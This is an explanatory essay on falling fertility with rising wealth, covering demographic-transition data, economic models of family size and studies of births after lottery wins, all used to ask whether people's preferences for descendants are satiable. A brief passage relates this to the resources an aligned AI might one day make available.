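# Fertility decline with rising wealth as evidence against scale-seeking preferences

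## The demographic transition and the argument drawn from it

The demographic transition is a society's shift from high death and birth rates to low ones as it grows richer. It began in Europe around the start of the nineteenth century and has since spread to most of the world. People who live after it could afford to raise more children than their ancestors did, but they have fewer. Some observers take this as evidence that people want only a few descendants and gain little from resources beyond what that requires. Some steps in this inference are weaker than others.

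### The stages of the transition

For most of history, high death rates roughly cancelled out high birth rates. This balance is the first stage of the demographic transition. World population grew from about 231 million at the birth of Christ to 438 million in 1500, which is about 0.04 percent a year, or about one percent per generation (Weil 2024, *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*). Thomas Malthus gave the classic explanation in 1798. More people on the same land lowered the standard of living, which slowed population growth because more people died and couples chose to have fewer children. By the same reasoning, people who get richer should have more children.

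In the second stage, death rates fall while birth rates stay high. The first countries to enter it (Europe, some of its colonial offshoots and Japan) did so in the late eighteenth or early nineteenth century. Weil attributes the fall in death rates, in roughly this order, to economic growth, clean water and other public health measures, changes in private behaviour that followed from a better understanding of disease, and medicine. Parents took time to notice that more of their children were surviving, and customs around marriage and childbearing also changed slowly, so populations grew rapidly. Countries that started later often got these improvements all at once, with antibiotics reaching people who were still malnourished. Their death rates fell faster and their populations grew faster than Europe's ever had.

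Birth rates fall in the third stage, and population growth slows. Textbook diagrams then add a fourth stage, in which birth and death rates settle at the same low level and population holds steady again. Weil calls this final convergence a fiction. Scarce land once tied births to deaths, and nothing in a modern rich economy does that. Fertility dropped below the level that keeps a population constant in the United Kingdom in 1973, in Japan in 1974, in China in 1992 and in Brazil in 2005, and in South Korea it was down to 0.72 children per woman by 2023. Populations start to shrink only later, because the large generations of the past are still having children or still alive, and Japan's did not begin to shrink until 2012.

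Malthus's claim about income is the part of his model that bears on preferences, and it is where, in Weil's words, things have "gone off the rails". People in rich countries have living standards Malthus could not have imagined, yet they have far fewer babies than the people he observed.

### How demographers count children

The South Korean figure of 0.72 is a total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her fertile years at the birth rates of one given year. Statisticians calculate it by adding up that year's birth rates for women of each age, from 15 to the end of the fertile years. It is easy to misread because the 20-year-olds and the 40-year-olds in the sum are different people, so it doesn't describe any actual woman's life. Completed fertility is the average number of children that the women of one birth cohort have actually had by the end of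 their fertile years.

The total fertility rate and completed family size differ when women postpone having children. Suppose that every woman has exactly two children, but the average age at birth rises by a tenth of a year every year. Some births then move from each calendar year into a later one, and the total fertility rate is 1.8 for as long as the postponement continues, even though every woman still has two children. *New cohort fertility forecasts for the developed world* (2013) covered 37 developed countries and found a gap of this kind in many "low fertility" ones, where the annual rate was 1.5 but women's families averaged about 1.8 children.

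An argument about what people want should therefore rest on completed fertility where it can. Completed figures exist only for women who have finished having children, so the series in Our World in Data's *Completed cohort fertility rate* (2025) ends with women born in 1974. But postponement alone does not explain the decline. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) finds that where completed fertility has fallen low, it has not afterwards recovered. It traces the fall both to more women having no children and to smaller families among those who do. This split is a first complication in inferring preferences from average fertility. A mother who stops at two may well have as many children as she wants, but birth statistics don't show whether a childless woman wanted none or wanted children and did not have them.

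The replacement level is the fertility rate that keeps a population constant without migration. Geruso and Spears derive it in an earlier chapter, *With a Whimper*. Without sex selection, about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so 100 women need 205 births to have 100 daughters, plus a few more to make up for daughters who die before they can have children. The replacement level is therefore 2.05 divided by the share of girls who survive to childbearing age. If 98 percent survive, it is 2.09, usually rounded to 2.1. If only 41 percent survive, it is 5.

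### Where world fertility stands

Women worldwide had almost 5 children each on average in 1950, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?* The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the average at 3.31 in 1990 and 2.25 in 2024. According to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025), fertility fell in every UN region and every country income group between 2000 and 2025, though it remains at 4 or higher in much of Africa and in some poor countries elsewhere.

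In August 2026, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick wrote in *Terra Incognita* that global fertility is now likely below replacement, which no war or pandemic had ever brought about. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) reprints their abstract. They estimate at most 2.19 children per woman for 2026, compared with the UN's 2.23, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*.

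The gap comes mostly from newer data. Recent birth registrations in countries including Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines were lower than the UN had expected. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, puts the shortfall at about 1.65 million births, or 9.3 percent, across 37 countries. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also suspect that the figures for some African countries count too many births.

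Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also use a higher replacement level for the world than the 2.1 that fits a rich country. Pielke (2025), in *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse Than You Think*, relays Fernández-Villaverde's reasons for putting it nearer 2.2. In poorer countries more young women die, and in some of them selective abortion leaves fewer girls. The higher threshold matters at least as much as the newer data. A rate of 2.19 would still be above replacement if the threshold were 2.1, and even the UN's own 2.23 is only 0.03 above 2.20. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick concede that differences this small are within the measurement error, and they care more about the direction than about the year fertility falls below replacement.

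They disagree with the UN much more about the future. They expect world population to peak at around nine billion in about 2056, while the UN's central projection is a peak of 10.29 billion in 2084. Part of the difference comes from the UN's assumption, in a passage that Pielke quotes, that fertility in countries already past their population peak will rise slowly to 1.4 by 2100. Fernández-Villaverde sees little reason to expect that.

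Where fertility is falling matters more to the question of preferences than the date of the peak does. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find the recent fall concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women. Qazinform lists total fertility rates for 2025 of 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.35 in Iran, while Our World in Data puts the United States, the United Kingdom and France at 1.5 to 1.6. Thais are much poorer than Americans and have fewer children, so wealth alone cannot explain low birth rates. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick review the common explanations and find that none fits the whole pattern. They offer what they call a conjecture, that modern life makes a third child a heavy burden and childlessness easy.

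### Births and surviving children

A person who wants descendants wants children who survive, and the number of surviving children per woman has hardly fallen, even though births per woman have fallen by three fifths. Before the transition, Weil notes, a woman who reached adulthood was likely to have five or more children. But population hardly grew, so only about two of those children can have reached adulthood. American women born in 1960 had 2.0 children each, and nearly all of those children survived.

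South Korea is the extreme case in the other direction. Compared with a premodern baseline of five births and two surviving children per woman, its fertility rate of 0.72 is a drop of 86 percent in births and roughly two thirds in surviving children. Both figures are rough, because the baseline is typical of premodern populations in general rather than a Korean count, and because 0.72 is an annual rate that postponed births may be lowering. Even with a generous correction, South Koreans are having fewer surviving children than people did when most children died.

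Between these endpoints came decades of fast growth, when deaths had fallen but births had not, and the typical mother must have had well over two surviving children. Many accounts of the transition hold that parents were aiming for a certain number of survivors all along, and had fewer births once fewer were needed to reach it. Weil accepts this as probably the main cause of the decline in births in most countries, but not the only one, because the number of surviving children people would have had anyway was also shrinking.

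If people wanted ever more descendants, modern wealth should have left the average mother with many more living children than the two her premodern ancestors had. The argument from fertility to preferences therefore does not strictly need that number to have fallen, since a constant number would count against such a preference almost as much.

### The argument in premises

A scale-seeking preference is a desire for more of something that weakens little as the amount grows. Someone with a scale-seeking preference for descendants would value a tenth child nearly as much as a second. A satiable preference is satisfied by a modest amount, so further resources add little. Someone who wants two or three children, has them, and then spends a pay rise on a bigger house has a satiable preference for descendants. Preferences can fall anywhere between the two, since a desire can weaken slowly without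 ever running out.

Both terms can apply to two different things. A person may want more descendants of his or her own, or may want more people to exist, whoever their parents are. *With a Whimper*, by Geruso and Spears, illustrates how much these can differ. It starts from a diagram by the philosopher William MacAskill, who pictures humanity's possible future as rows of stick figures, each standing for ten billion lives. If ten billion people lived on Earth at a time for the next five hundred million years, he would need five million figures. Geruso and Spears write that they hope so many excellent lives happen, then ask who would bear and raise all those children. If the whole world settled at the American rate of 1.66 children per woman, fewer than 30 billion people would ever be born from now on, after some 120 billion so far, and MacAskill's five million figures would shrink to three.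 Nobody in that scenario has to want a small humanity, because the total results from each couple's decision about its own family.

With these distinctions in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Over the past two centuries, people in much of the world became far richer.
2. If people had scale-seeking preferences for descendants, they would have turned a good part of the new wealth into more descendants.
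3. They had fewer.
4. So their preferences for descendants are not scale-seeking.

The argument is valid, and its first premise is beyond dispute for rich countries. The third premise holds for births nearly everywhere and, with the qualifications above, for surviving children. Most of the problems are in the second premise and in how people use the conclusion.

The most obvious gap in the argument is the cost of children. If raising a child has become more expensive at least as fast as parents have become richer, even people who badly want more children might have fewer, and economic models of fertility try to separate the effects of cost and income. Someone who would like six children may also start too late, be unable to conceive, or never find a partner. Selection could make today's average temporary, because people who want large families will make up a growing share of the population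 if they pass that wish on to their children. The conclusion also covers only people's own families, so inferring that humans do not want a large humanity requires a further premise.

The argument also does not quite establish its usual conclusion, that human preferences are satiable. A couple who wanted three children and could already afford them would presumably still have three after their income doubled. Satiation therefore explains why fertility did not rise with wealth, but not why it fell. Something besides wealth must have changed, either the cost of having children or the number people wanted. If the number people wanted changed, then the desire for children depends on the surrounding culture and could presumably change back.

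The decline in fertility matters beyond demography because advanced AI may one day open up vastly more resources than humanity now has, in space as well as on Earth. An aligned AI reliably acts on the preferences or values its makers intend it to serve. If it served people who want two or three children each and care little how many strangers exist, a small share of those resources would support all the population they want, and the rest would be free for other purposes. There would be no such surplus if the people it served had scale-seeking preferences, because every additional star system could hold more of what they want.

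## What falling family size can and cannot reveal about preferences

Falling fertility would be much stronger evidence against scale-seeking preferences if people had become richer without their wages rising. Most of the new wealth came as higher wages, which give parents more money to spend but also increase the income they lose for each hour away from work. Because children take many hours to raise, they become more expensive as parents become better able to afford them.

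### Income and the price of a parent's time

The wealth effect is the change in the number of children that results from parents having more to spend. The price effect is the change that results from each child costing more. When wages rise, the two effects work in opposite directions, and birth statistics show only their sum.

In 1960, the economist Gary Becker began explaining family size by incomes and prices, taking tastes as fixed. Many people at the time thought that the taste for children had waned, according to *Gary Becker on the Quantity and Quality of Children* (Doepke, 2014). Becker compared children to cars and houses. Richer households mostly buy better cars rather than more cars, and he expected richer parents to spend much more on each child and to have slightly more children. Most data showed them having fewer. In 1960 he attributed this to poorer couples knowing less about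 birth control and so having more children than they wanted. Jacob Mincer introduced the price of time into the theory in a 1963 paper, and Becker's 1965 work on how households use their time helped make it standard.

The pattern these theories have to explain is large. *Fertility Theories* (Jones, Schoonbroodt and Tertilt, 2010) compares American wives born between 1826 and 1960, using the typical income of the husband's occupation. The oldest group had an average of 5.59 children on an income of about $4,150 a year in 2000 dollars, while the youngest had 1.80 on about $54,500. Among wives of the same generation, those with 10 percent more family income had roughly 3 percent fewer children, or about 2 percent fewer in the youngest groups. The baby boom was an exception to the decline between generations. Women born in the late 1920s had 3.11 children, compared with 2.30 for women born twenty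 years earlier, although their husbands' occupations paid about 50 percent more.

### Three parents with the same two children

A small model shows how little such figures reveal about the number of children people want. Let w be what a parent would earn over a full working life, and A any unearned wealth, such as a lottery prize. Each child takes a share f of a working life. The parent can provide this care or hire someone at the same wage, so a child costs f·w either way. The parent consumes whatever is left, c. With n children the budget is

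c + f·w·n = w + A

Suppose one child takes 15 percent of a working life, so f = 0.15. Three parents face this budget with different preferences:

- The scale-seeking parent maximises ln c + b·n. The logarithm means that each extra dollar of consumption matters less than the last, but the tenth child adds as much satisfaction, b, as the first.
- The logarithmic parent maximises 0.7·ln c + 0.3·ln n. Each further child adds less than the one before, though always something.
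- The satiable parent wants exactly 2 children and spends the rest on consumption.

The scale-seeking parent keeps adding children until the satisfaction from one more, b, equals the satisfaction from consuming the money instead, f·w/c. Consumption is therefore f·w/b, and the rest of the parent's wealth goes to children. The number of children is (1 + A/w)/f − 1/b, which is 2 when A is zero and b is about 0.214. The logarithmic parent always spends 30 percent of total wealth on children and so has 0.3·(1 + A/w)/f of them, which is also 2 when A is zero.

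The wage appears in these formulas only through the ratio A/w. For a parent with no unearned wealth it drops out altogether.

| | Scale-seeking | Logarithmic | Satiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage w, no unearned wealth | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wage 10w, no unearned wealth | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wage w, unearned wealth equal to w | 8.7 | 4 | 2 |

All three parents still have 2 children when their wages rise tenfold, so someone who watched them grow rich through work could not tell which of them wanted more. Unearned wealth distinguishes them because it increases what they can spend without changing the price of a child. The scale-seeking parent spends the entire windfall on children, the logarithmic parent spends 30 percent of it, and the satiable parent spends none. This is why births after lottery wins matter so much to the argument. Interest on savings is a poorer test, as Jones and colleagues note, because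 people who save out of their wages have savings in proportion to those wages.

Raising 8.7 children takes 1.3 working lives, so the scale-seeking parent has to hire help. If parents had to do all the childcare themselves, the limit would be 1/0.15, or 6.7 children. The scale-seeking parent would then give up work and have 6.7, and the other two parents would still have 4 and 2.

The flat line depends on time being the only cost of children. Suppose instead that half the original cost was for goods such as food and clothing, whose prices don't rise with wages. At the tenfold wage, the scale-seeking parent would then have about 7.5 children and the logarithmic parent 3.6, so a flat trend would be evidence of satiation. The trend reveals less about preferences when a larger share of the cost rises with wages.

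### What makes fertility fall

Fertility did not stay flat, so economists usually add to the model the assumption that parents are quite willing to replace children with other things when children become expensive. They measure this willingness by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the ratio of consumption to children rises when children become one percent more expensive relative to consumption. The logarithmic parent has an elasticity of 1, so the wealth and price effects cancel. Above 1, the price effect is larger. With an elasticity of 1.5, a parent who starts with 2 children has 0.8 on average after a tenfold wage rise.

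Jones and colleagues reviewed the main economic theories of fertility to see which imply fewer children at higher incomes. They found that most wage-based explanations need an elasticity above 1, or a close equivalent, and called for research to estimate it. Córdoba and Ripoll (2018), in *The Elasticity of Intergenerational Substitution, Parental Altruism, and Fertility Choice*, find support for an elasticity well above 1 in a model fitted to data. However, their elasticity measures how readily people trade their own consumption against their children's consumption, not against the number of children they have.

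The parent whose family shrinks from 2 children to 0.8 has a high elasticity but is not satiated. If unearned wealth doubled the family's total resources and the wage stayed the same, that parent would have twice as many children.

A scale-seeking parent, who wants descendants without limit, can still have fewer children as wages rise, so the second premise of the argument is false as it stands. Suppose that the satisfaction from extra consumption fades slightly more slowly than the logarithm implies, so that utility from consumption is c^0.05/0.05 instead of ln c, while the tenth child is still worth as much as the first. A tenfold increase in the wage now reduces the number of children from 2 to 1.4. A windfall equal to lifetime earnings at the new wage would then raise the number to about 8.1, because the parent would spend all of it on children.

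Nearly the opposite preference can produce the same downward trend. Jones and colleagues also consider parents who value each extra unit of consumption as much as the last, but each extra child less. These parents would spend all of a windfall on themselves, but they too have fewer children as wages rise, so wage history can't distinguish the two preferences.

Rising pay for women relative to men is another possible cause, and it requires no special elasticity. If only the mother's time goes into raising children and preferences are logarithmic, the number of children is proportional to 1 + (husband's wage)/(wife's wage). A couple that has 3 children when she earns half as much as he does would have 2 if she earned the same. If both wages then rise at the same rate, the number of children does not change.

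In such a family the husband's earnings work a little like unearned wealth, because they add income without changing the price of the mother's time. Bloom, Kuhn and Prettner (2024), in *Fertility in High-Income Countries*, see ample support for the view that higher male earnings raise fertility where women do most of the childcare, but Jones and colleagues call the evidence very mixed. One study they review found that a higher male wage led to more children among black and Hispanic American women. In another, a higher predicted wage for the husband was associated with smaller completed families among older wives. Well-paid men also tend to marry women who could earn well, so the effect of the husband's pay is hard to isolate.

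Differences in family size between rich and poor may reflect differences in taste rather than an effect of income. People who want large families expect to spend less time at work, so they have less reason to invest in a career and end up earning less. Jones and colleagues find that this explanation works under weaker assumptions than explanations that start from wages. Some evidence from American parents also supports it. Those whose first two children are of the same sex are more likely to want a third, and they already work and earn less before it is born. But differences in taste between families cannot explain why average family size fell over two centuries, unless tastes changed or children came to need more time.

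### The number of children and spending per child

Economists use "child quality" for what parents invest in each child, such as schooling, a separate bedroom or music lessons. Becker's 1960 paper introduced the idea, and he and Gregg Lewis formalized it in 1973. Quality and number are linked because parents pay for quality once per child. If a couple who spend $100,000 on each of their two children decide that a proper upbringing costs $150,000, they pay $100,000 more for those two, and a third child becomes $50,000 more expensive. Each extra child also makes a given improvement in quality more expensive.

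Doepke explains that richer parents who want both more children and better-provided ones can therefore end up with fewer, because their higher standards raise the price of each child. But Jones and colleagues show that this trade-off alone does not make fertility fall. If preferences are logarithmic and the cost of children is entirely time, spending per child rises in exact proportion to the wage. Each child then takes the same share of the parent's resources as before, so the number of children does not change.

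For family size to fall as wages rise, spending per child must rise faster than the wage. Becker and Nigel Tomes gave a reason in 1976. Some of a child's quality comes free, from inborn ability or (on another reading) from public schools. Poor parents rely heavily on the free part and spend little per child. Richer parents want much more quality than the free part provides, and pay for the difference.

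Suppose parents have logarithmic preferences and spend half their lifetime wealth on children. Each child takes 15 percent of a working life, and the free part of its upbringing is worth 5 percent of the poorer parent's lifetime earnings. The poorer parent has 3 children and spends 1.7 percent of lifetime earnings on each, in addition to the time. A parent with the same tastes and ten times the wage spends 9.2 percent on each and has about 2.1 children. Even higher wages would reduce the number only to 2. With a windfall equal to lifetime earnings, the poorer parent would have 6 children and spend the same amount on each. Here too, fertility falls as wages rise, although nobody's desire for children is satiable.

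Support for the trade-off is weaker in rich countries than in poor ones. Economists have tested it with twins, who give some parents an extra child by chance. Doepke reports that studies in Norway and Israel found little or no effect of family size on education, while similar studies in developing countries found one. He attributes the difference to free schooling and bans on child labour, which mean that parents in rich countries rarely have to take an older child out of school to afford a younger one. But the twin studies test only whether an extra child lowers spending on its siblings. They do not test the half of the theory that could explain low fertility, which is that parents who expect to pay for years of tutoring decide against a third child.

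### Parents who care how their descendants fare

In the models so far, parents care about the number of their children as such, which Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, calls a warm-glow effect. Becker and Robert Barro built a different model in which parents care how well their children's lives go. They published it in several versions, including Becker and Barro (1986), in *A Reformulation of the Economic Theory of Fertility*, and Barro and Becker (1989), in *Fertility Choice in a Model of Economic Growth*, which extends it to a whole economy. The parent's wellbeing, U₀, is

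U₀ = v(c₀) + a·n^(−e)·n·U₁

Here v(c₀) is the satisfaction from the parent's own consumption, n is the number of children and U₁ is the wellbeing of each child. The constant a is the weight on an only child. The weight on each child falls as the number of children grows and equals a·n^(−e), so all the children together count for a·n^(1−e). Each child's wellbeing depends on its own children by the same formula, so the parent cares about every later generation.

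The exponent e, which Becker and Barro assume lies between 0 and 1, measures how quickly a parent's concern for each child falls as the number of children rises. At e = 0, the preference is purely scale-seeking: concern for each child does not fall, so twice as many equally happy children are worth twice as much to the parent. As e approaches 1, the number of children hardly matters, and the parent cares almost only about the children's average well-being.

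For values of e between 0 and 1, with each child's wellbeing held fixed, a tenth child adds 83 percent as much as a second if e is 0.1, 39 percent if e is 0.5 and 18 percent if e is 0.9. Only values near zero fit the definition of a scale-seeking preference, although there is no natural cutoff.

Even high values of e fall short of satiation. For people to want children at all, Becker and Barro must also assume that e plus the elasticity of v (the percentage gain in satisfaction from one percent more consumption) is less than 1. With a constant elasticity and a constant cost per child, an inheritance then always raises the number of children by a larger percentage than it raises the parent's own consumption. For example, if the elasticity is 0.3 and an inheritance raises the parent's consumption by 10 percent, the number of children nearly doubles when e is 0.1 and still rises by 12 percent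 when e is 0.6.

Becker and Barro conclude that more inherited wealth increases only the "scale of a dynastic family". The heirs have more children, and each later descendant lives exactly as well as they would have without the inheritance. No permitted value of e lets the model describe a person who wants two children and no more. Economists who fit this model to falling birth rates have therefore already ruled out satiation, so whether the fit succeeds or fails does not test for it.

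Becker and Barro's model doesn't easily explain a continuing fall in birth rates. In the model, steady economic growth lowers fertility to a new level, where it stays. For fertility to keep falling, economic growth must keep accelerating, interest rates must keep dropping, or growth in the cost of descendants must accelerate for some other reason. Jones and colleagues add that the wage level has no effect on fertility when raising children takes only time. A well-paid parent gives up more income to raise a child, but that child will probably be well paid too, which an altruistic parent values, so the higher cost and the higher benefit cancel out.

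Jones and Schoonbroodt (2007), in *Complements versus Substitutes and Trends in Fertility Choice in Dynastic Models*, attribute the problem to a hidden assumption in the original version. It treats the number of children and their wellbeing as complements, so parents want more children when they expect them to live well. If the two are substitutes, parents who expect their children to prosper are content with fewer, and the model can reproduce much more of the historical decline. This seems plausible for many modern parents. But this assumption requires an elasticity of substitution below 1, whereas the simple price-of-time model needs one above 1 to explain why richer families in the same generation have fewer children. Jones and colleagues acknowledge an impasse in explaining both facts with one such model of wages.

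### Cheap care and parents who need not work

The wages parents give up to raise children seem a poor explanation for small families among people who can easily hire a nanny. In the worked model, hired care cost as much as the parent's own time. If the parent's wage instead rises tenfold while carers still work for the old wage, the satiable parent still has 2 children, but the logarithmic parent has 20 and the scale-seeking parent 62. Well-paid people in places where domestic help is cheap don't have nearly as many children as those last two parents.

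Jones and colleagues acknowledge that if parents can hire care freely, fertility should fall with the wage only among people who earn less than a nanny, and rise with it among everyone who earns more. Their American data show no such V shape. They suggest that parents may have to supervise a nanny, which takes up their own expensive time, or may want to spend that time with their children themselves. As far as they knew in 2010, nobody had built a serious model of these ideas. They did work out one case in which high earners hire nannies and still have small families, but those people have few children because they care more about consumption, not because their time is expensive.

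The objection is weaker over the long run because carers' wages rise too. A nanny in a rich country today costs far more than a servant did in 1850. The objection applies mainly to comparisons within one society, where the evidence gives some support to the price of time as an explanation. Bloom and colleagues report that the decline in fertility has eased among highly educated, high-earning people, which the ability to buy childcare can explain. The 2023 version of their *Fertility in High-Income Countries* also cites a 1989 finding by John Ermisch that affordable childcare weakens the negative effect of women's wages on fertility and may even reverse it. Cheaper care does seem to lead to somewhat more children, but far fewer than the logarithmic parent's 20 children. The price of time is a weaker explanation for the middle-income countries where fertility has fallen fastest in recent years.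 Changes in what people there regard as a normal family may matter more.

Parents without paid work raise a related difficulty. Few married American women had jobs in the nineteenth century, yet fertility was already falling steeply. The standard reply is that time at home has value too. An hour with a baby is an hour not spent on cooking, sewing or rest, and a woman in a richer household may have better uses for it. Jones and colleagues show that this reply needs much the same assumptions as before. Either the elasticity of substitution is above 1 and high-earning men marry women who are also more productive at home, or a household needs more of the wife's time to use what the husband's income buys. Neither assumption is absurd, but productivity at home is very hard to measure, so the reply is also hard to refute.

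The wish to raise one's own children may be the most natural answer to the problem of nannies, and it makes the link to satiation less direct. A parent who wants only children he or she can raise in person will run out of time long before money. In the worked model, that happens at 6.7 children, or sooner if the parent also wants some rest. Beyond that point, more wealth does not lead to more children, even if the parent would gladly have ten if the day were longer.

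## Births after lottery wins and other unearned wealth

Lottery prizes are about the cleanest form of unearned wealth for researchers to study. In the small model, a prize equal to a lifetime's earnings led the scale-seeking parent to have almost seven more children, the logarithmic parent two more and the satiable parent none. Real winners in Sweden, the United States and Taiwan had, on average, a small fraction of an extra child.

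### Swedish winners

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, in *Fortunate Families?*, followed 76,859 people who were between 18 and 44 when they took part in one of three Swedish lotteries between 1986 and 2011. One lottery came with a type of savings account, another was a scratch card, and the third was a monthly subscription. The typical participant was about 34 and already had one or two children.

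People who buy more lottery tickets win more often, and they may also differ in ways that affect how many children they have. Cesarini and colleagues therefore sorted players into groups within which chance alone decided the size of the prize. Some scratch-card winners, for instance, drew their prize on television from a known list. If two of them drew from the same list in the same year, luck alone determined whether each got 50,000 kronor or 5 million. Within these groups, a player's age, sex, income and number of children before the draw did not predict the prize. The researchers then used government registers to track births for up to ten years.

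Most of the prizes were small, with 76,039 of the 88,124 draws in the sample paying between 1,000 and 10,000 kronor. But 545 paid more than a million kronor (about $140,000), including 46 that paid more than 5 million, and the estimates depend mostly on these large prizes. A million kronor was about 5.6 years of disposable income for the median Swedish adult in 2010.

The table gives the number of extra children per million kronor won. The 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets are calculated from the published standard errors.

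| Years after the draw | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.021 (0.001 to 0.040) | 0.002 (−0.013 to 0.017) |
| 5 | 0.043 (0.007 to 0.079) | 0.009 (−0.024 to 0.041) |
| 10 | 0.056 (0.004 to 0.108) | 0.008 (−0.029 to 0.045) |

Over ten years, a million kronor each for 18 men led to about one extra child among them, an increase of 14 percent over the average of 0.42 children that male winners of small prizes had in the same period. The confidence intervals for men only just exclude zero. Cesarini and colleagues ran 27 tests across births, marriage and divorce, and the men's results remain significant after a correction that allows about one false positive in ten.

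The estimates show no clear effect for women, although the difference between men and women could be due to chance. The gap is widest among winners over 35. Among younger winners, the estimates are positive for both sexes but imprecise. Cesarini and colleagues suspect that biology explains much of the gap, since a man who wins at 40 can more easily have a child than a woman of the same age. They doubt that the gap arises because Swedish men want more children than women do, since both sexes report nearly the same ideal number.

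### How much of the men's effect runs through marriage

Winning a million kronor raised unmarried men's chance of marrying within five years by 4.7 percentage points, from a base of 16 percent, and the increase was concentrated among men with below-median incomes. Married people have more children, so some of the extra births may have resulted from the extra marriages.

Cesarini and colleagues estimated how many of the men's extra births came from changes in marriage and divorce. They multiplied those changes by the difference in later births between married men and unmarried or divorced ones. By this estimate, the changes accounted for 22 percent of the extra births after two years, 43 percent after five and 30 percent after ten. The calculation assumes that the prize didn't lead men to marry by making them want children. If a man married because he could now afford a family, the marriage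 was a step towards having the children he wanted and shouldn't be counted as a separate cause.

A man who has a child after a lottery win because he has finally found a wife probably wanted a child before he won. This suggests an unmet wish for a first or second child rather than a wish for as many children as possible. If money makes a man more attractive only because it puts him ahead of other men, the effect would disappear when everyone gets richer. In that case, Cesarini and colleagues note, their estimates are probably an upper bound on how much a general rise in wealth would increase births.

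### American winners and the timing of births

Bulman, Goodman and Isen (2025), in *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility*, used a much larger sample. They used US tax records to identify more than 888,000 people who won at least $1,000 in a state lottery between 2000 and 2019, at ages 25 to 44. They identified the winners' children through Social Security card applications.

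American records do not show which lottery someone played, so Bulman and colleagues could not build groups like the Swedish ones. They compared winners before and after the win, and winners of large prizes with winners of small ones. They also used people who won later as a comparison group, treating them as if they had won six years earlier than they did. Any difference between future winners of large and small prizes cannot come from the money, because they did not have it yet.

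The money brought some births forward. In the year after the win, each $100,000 raised the chance that a childless winner had a baby by 0.9 percentage points, a fifth more than the usual 4.5 percent. For all winners together the increase was 0.4 points. But over five years, $100,000 added only 0.0007 children per winner, with an interval from −0.009 to 0.010. (These estimates cover prizes up to $500,000.)

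Bulman and colleagues conclude that lottery winnings affected the timing of births but hardly affected the number. For childless winners, this goes slightly beyond the evidence. Their total births over five years were 0.005 higher, with an interval from −0.009 to 0.019, so the whole first-year increase could have lasted. That would still be less than one extra child per hundred winners of $100,000.

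Splitting the sample by sex or marital status does not uncover a group with a large response:

| Winners | Extra children after five years, per $100,000 |
|---|---|
| Men | 0.003 (−0.009 to 0.015) |
| Women | −0.003 (−0.017 to 0.011) |
| Single before the win | 0.003 (−0.010 to 0.016) |
| Married before the win | 0.002 (−0.014 to 0.017) |

Single winners account for most of the change in timing. Among childless, unmarried winners, more than half of the additional births in the year after the win coincided with a new marriage. American men and women both married more after winning, by 2.7 percentage points per $100,000 in the first year, although about half of that increase faded within five years. Yet their total number of births barely changed, which makes it less certain that a prize adds children just by adding marriages.

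Bulman and colleagues also checked whether new parents were working or studying. In the comparison group, people who had just had a baby were four times as likely to be doing at least one of these as to be doing neither. But the increase in births due to prize money was nearly twice as large among parents who did neither. Some winners evidently used the money to stay at home with a baby. Some parents may want a big family but lack the time, and a prize can let them work less. Winners who used the money this way did so mostly for a first child, and they did not go on to have large families, at least within five years.

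### Other windfalls

Cesarini and colleagues converted the Swedish and American results to the same scale, along with an estimate from Taiwan. Five years after a $100,000 win, the number of extra children per winner was 0.021 in Sweden, 0.014 in Taiwan and 0.001 in the United States. The combined estimate is 0.010 (interval 0.004 to 0.015), or about one extra child for every hundred winners. The three figures differ by slightly more than chance would normally produce (p ≈ 0.04). Bulman and colleagues restricted their sample to prizes like the Swedish ones and still found no difference between men and women. They therefore attribute the disagreement with the Swedish results to the two countries' laws and social conditions, but they reached this explanation by elimination and it may be wrong.

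In the Taiwanese study, Tsai, Han and colleagues (2025) found that winning five million Taiwan dollars led to 0.06 more children, mostly first children. About 29 percent of this effect came from higher marriage rates. Winners who were already parents had a smaller increase in births and spent more on the children they had, for example by buying homes near better schools and paying for education abroad, which fits the economists' idea of child quality.

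An older lottery had a larger effect. In 1832 the state of Georgia gave away land by lottery, and the average winner received a plot worth about five years of an unskilled labourer's pay. According to Cesarini and colleagues, Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie found that winners later had 0.18 more children than losers, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.32. The difference lasted for all 18 years that Bleakley and Ferrie studied.

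Five years' pay is about an eighth of what a parent earns in a 40-year working life, so a parent with logarithmic utility would have had an eighth more children. American wives born around 1826 had 5.6 children on average, so the increase would have been about 0.7 children. The Georgia winners' increase was about a quarter as large, though many of them must have had some of their children before the draw. Even in a farming society with very large families, people seem to have spent only a modest share of a windfall on having more children.

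Researchers have also studied windfalls where the effect of wealth is harder to isolate. Michael Lovenheim and Kevin Mumford studied American homeowners whose houses rose in value, and Dan Black and colleagues studied the Appalachian coal boom of the 1970s, which raised men's earnings in mining areas. Both teams found that births increased. Bulman and colleagues point out that such studies mostly capture births in the short run, so they can't easily distinguish additional children from children born sooner than they would have been. Prices also change in these cases. When house prices rise, an extra bedroom costs more, and a coal boom raises wages as well as wealth.

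Mining jobs went mostly to men, so the boom resembles a rise in a husband's pay that leaves unchanged what the mother would earn in the time she spends on children. Other studies of changes in earnings also tend to find that higher pay for men raises births or leaves them unchanged, while higher pay for women lowers them. Lottery wins did not have opposite effects by sex, since American winners of either sex had about as many children as they would have had anyway. The contrast suggests that higher wages for women lower fertility by increasing the earnings they give up to care for children, as the economic models hold.

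Bulman and colleagues observe that because extra wealth adds so few children, those models can explain why richer people have fewer children without assuming that other influences, such as the rising value of parents' time, are very strong. They also infer that unconditional government payments might lead some people to have children sooner but would do little to raise the total number of births.

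### Prizes measured in working lives

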